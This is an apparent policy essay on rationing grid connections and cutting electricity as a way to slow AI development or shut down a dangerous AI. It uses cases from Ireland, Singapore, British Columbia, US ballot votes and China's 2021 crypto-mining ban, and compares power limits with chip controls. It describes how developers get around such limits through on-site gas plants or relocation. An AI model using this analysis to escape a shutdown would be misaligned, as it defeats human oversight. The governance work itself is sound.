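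Data centers' electricity consumption in Ireland kept rising anyway. They used 14 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2021 and 22 percent in 2024, according to the national statistics office, largely because sites with older contracts were still adding computers, so refusing new connections today may not affect consumption for several years.

In December 2025 the Irish regulator replaced the near-freeze with conditions. New data centers must provide on-site or nearby generation or storage that matches their demand, and after a transition period must cover 80 percent of their annual use with new Irish renewable power. This makes sense for a small grid that is short of power plants, but it makes it harder to turn off an AI by cutting its grid power, because a new site may have enough generation to run without the grid.

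Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when they were using about 7 percent of its electricity. It reopened applications in 2022 as a competition judged partly on energy efficiency. In 2023 the government chose four proposals totaling about 80 MW, and a later round offered at least 200 MW. Singapore controlled its own growth well, but much of the demand moved to the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor. Data center capacity there went from about 10 MW in 2021 to more than 1,300 MW three years later, counting sites planned or under construction. Johor then began turning down applications itself to protect its water and power.

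British Columbia has come closest to rationing electricity for AI directly. In December 2022 the province suspended new grid connections for cryptocurrency mines, affecting 21 projects that had requested 1,403 MW. A court upheld the suspension in 2024. In 2025 the province announced that AI sites would compete for 300 MW every two years and other data centers for 100 MW. It wanted to save power for industries that create more jobs, but a government worried about AI risk could use the same method.

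Voters in the United States have started to impose limits on data centers. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures that would restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*, which lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' reasons. A month later, it is too early to measure any effect on construction. A developer that loses a vote in one town can try another, so scattered local votes probably affect where data centers are built more than how many are built.

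Because these limits were adopted for other reasons, they give poor protection against a dangerous AI. A developer can meet most objections from voters and regulators by recycling the site's water, paying for its power lines and running it on its own gas plant, but such a site may also be one of the hardest to shut down.

### China's ban on crypto mining

The closest test of using electricity against a whole computing industry was China's 2021 crackdown on cryptocurrency mining. Miners run specialized computers that compete to solve numerical puzzles for a reward, and China had more miners than any other country. The central government announced the crackdown on May 21, citing financial risk, and provincial officials then moved to cut off the miners' electricity. On June 18, Sichuan told its power companies to disconnect 26 suspected mining projects within two days. A nationwide ban followed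 in September.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research center at the University of Cambridge, estimates each country's share of Bitcoin mining from the internet addresses of miners in several large pools:

| | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

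China had held about three-quarters of the total in September 2019, so its share was already falling before the ban. The zero in August is almost certainly wrong. China's share reappeared at 22 percent in September, the month of the nationwide ban. Cambridge's researchers think many miners never stopped, but disguised their location by connecting through foreign servers until they felt confident enough to stop hiding it. The researchers say underground miners avoided detection by using off-grid electricity and spreading across many small sites.

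The cuts reduced the Bitcoin network's total computing power by about half between mid-May and early July 2021, but it was back to its old level by December. They therefore delayed the global industry by about seven months, and China permanently lost most of its share.

The miners who left soon strained electricity grids elsewhere. Kazakhstan's electricity demand rose by about 8 percent in 2021, instead of the usual 1 or 2 percent, and parts of the country had power shortages. The government limited new mines, and in late January 2022 the grid operator cut off the miners' supply. The government later allowed licensed miners to buy grid power only when there was a surplus. Iran banned mining for four months in the summer of 2021 because of blackouts, and Kosovo banned it in January 2022 and seized machines. Each government acted alone, and miners who could afford to move kept looking for cheap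 electricity elsewhere.

#### Where the comparison fails

Cryptocurrency mining is much easier to relocate than AI training. A mining machine weighs about 15 kilograms, runs on its own, and needs only a power socket and a slow internet connection. An AI rack can weigh more than a pickup truck, according to the IEA, and usually needs liquid cooling. A large training run also needs thousands of chips with fast links between them. If one government cut off AI training as China cut off mining, developers would need a vacant building elsewhere that was ready for the equipment, and there are few of these.

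Leading AI chips are also harder to replace than mining machines, because they are scarce and the United States restricts their export. A government that refuses new connections could therefore hold back training for longer than China held back mining. Inference can run in ordinary commercial buildings, so, like mining, it is harder to hold back this way.

AI companies are harder to push out than miners in one respect, because electricity is a smaller share of their costs. It is most of a miner's running cost, so miners go wherever it is cheap. Horn puts electricity at about a quarter of a data center's cost, which looks far too high for AI. A gigawatt of AI hardware that rents for $3.75 million an hour needs about 1,250 MW with cooling. At $80 per megawatt-hour, that power costs $100,000 an hour, less than 3 percent of the rent, so even tripling its price would hardly discourage an AI company.

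### Going around the limit

The main objection to rationing connections is that data center builders will generate their own power or build abroad. The government would then face nearly as much AI as before and have less control over it. The usual reply is that both alternatives are slower and more expensive.

According to the IEA, a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the site's demand, because engines break down and AI loads swing sharply. An AI company can afford the extra capacity, and waiting for a grid connection would cost it far more. At the same rental price, a month without a 1 GW site means $2.7 billion of lost computing.

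The claim about time is stronger. Gas turbines now take about five years to arrive, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings, so a developer that hasn't ordered any may get power no sooner than one waiting for a grid connection. Colossus avoided the wait by renting turbines, but there aren't enough rental turbines for every developer. The IEA expects on-site gas to power between 15 and 27 GW of data centers by 2030. It also expects data centers' annual electricity use to grow from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2030, an increase equivalent to 53 GW of constant demand. On-site gas could therefore cover about half of the growth at most, and the rest would still need a grid.

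Those forecasts assume that governments are trying to connect data centers. If a large country deliberately refused to connect them, more developers would order turbines and manufacturers would have a reason to expand production. The reply therefore holds for a few years but weakens the longer the limit lasts.

Moving abroad also takes time, since other countries have queues too. Britain's demand queue grew from 41 to 125 GW in seven months, according to Greenberg's *Ofgem Consults on Energy Grid Reform Amid Data Centre Surge*. But a willing neighbor can attract projects quickly, as Johor did, and a country that wants AI investment could put data centers at the front of its queue.

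Even a short delay would matter while AI is growing this fast. With computing power growing 3.3-fold a year, if every addition arrived six months late, the world would at any given moment have

1 / 3.3<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 0.55

of the computing power it would otherwise have had, or 45 percent less. If builders got half of the additions running on time in other ways, the reduction would be about 22 percent. Either would give safety researchers and regulators some extra months, provided they used them.

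Besides applying the same rules to on-site plants, a government could offer incentives that keep data centers on the grid. Texas lets large customers connect sooner if they build generation on site or allow ERCOT to reduce their load automatically when local lines are overloaded. National Law Review describes a federal order that requires PJM to offer interruptible service to data centers beside power plants. Interruptible service keeps a site on the grid and gives the grid operator practice in reducing its load, so a government that wants to preserve the option of a shutdown should favor it over on-site generation.

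### Electricity compared with chips

People who want to limit AI more often start with chips than with electricity. In a report cited by Gao and colleagues, Sastry and others call computing hardware an exceptionally good point of control because chips can be detected, counted and withheld, and their supply chain is very concentrated. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop large training runs by limiting chip production, registering every chip and licensing its use. They acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready and that the political will may not exist.

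| | Electricity | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can produce it | Almost any country and many companies | Very few companies; TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading chips |
| How to get around a limit | Build a power plant or find another grid | Smuggle chips, or spend many years building a rival industry |
| Control after delivery | The supplier can stop it at any moment | Little, unless the chip requires a renewable license |
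| Other users | Everyone | Mostly data centers |

Restricting chips is a better way to slow AI growth than restricting grid connections. A developer that is refused a connection can generate its own power from gas, but there is no comparable substitute for advanced chips. Making them requires machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to build. Restricting chips also doesn't affect anyone else's electricity supply.

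Cutting off electricity can stop chips that are already installed, which a limit on chip production cannot do. Millions are running, and most have no license that an authority could revoke, but a utility can still disconnect the buildings they are in.

Records of chip sales and grid connections would be more useful together. A company that buys 100,000 leading chips needs about 180 MW to run and cool them. Regulators would have good reason to ask where the chips went if no utility has a connection of that size in the company's name, and to visit a site that draws 180 MW if nobody has sold it any chips.
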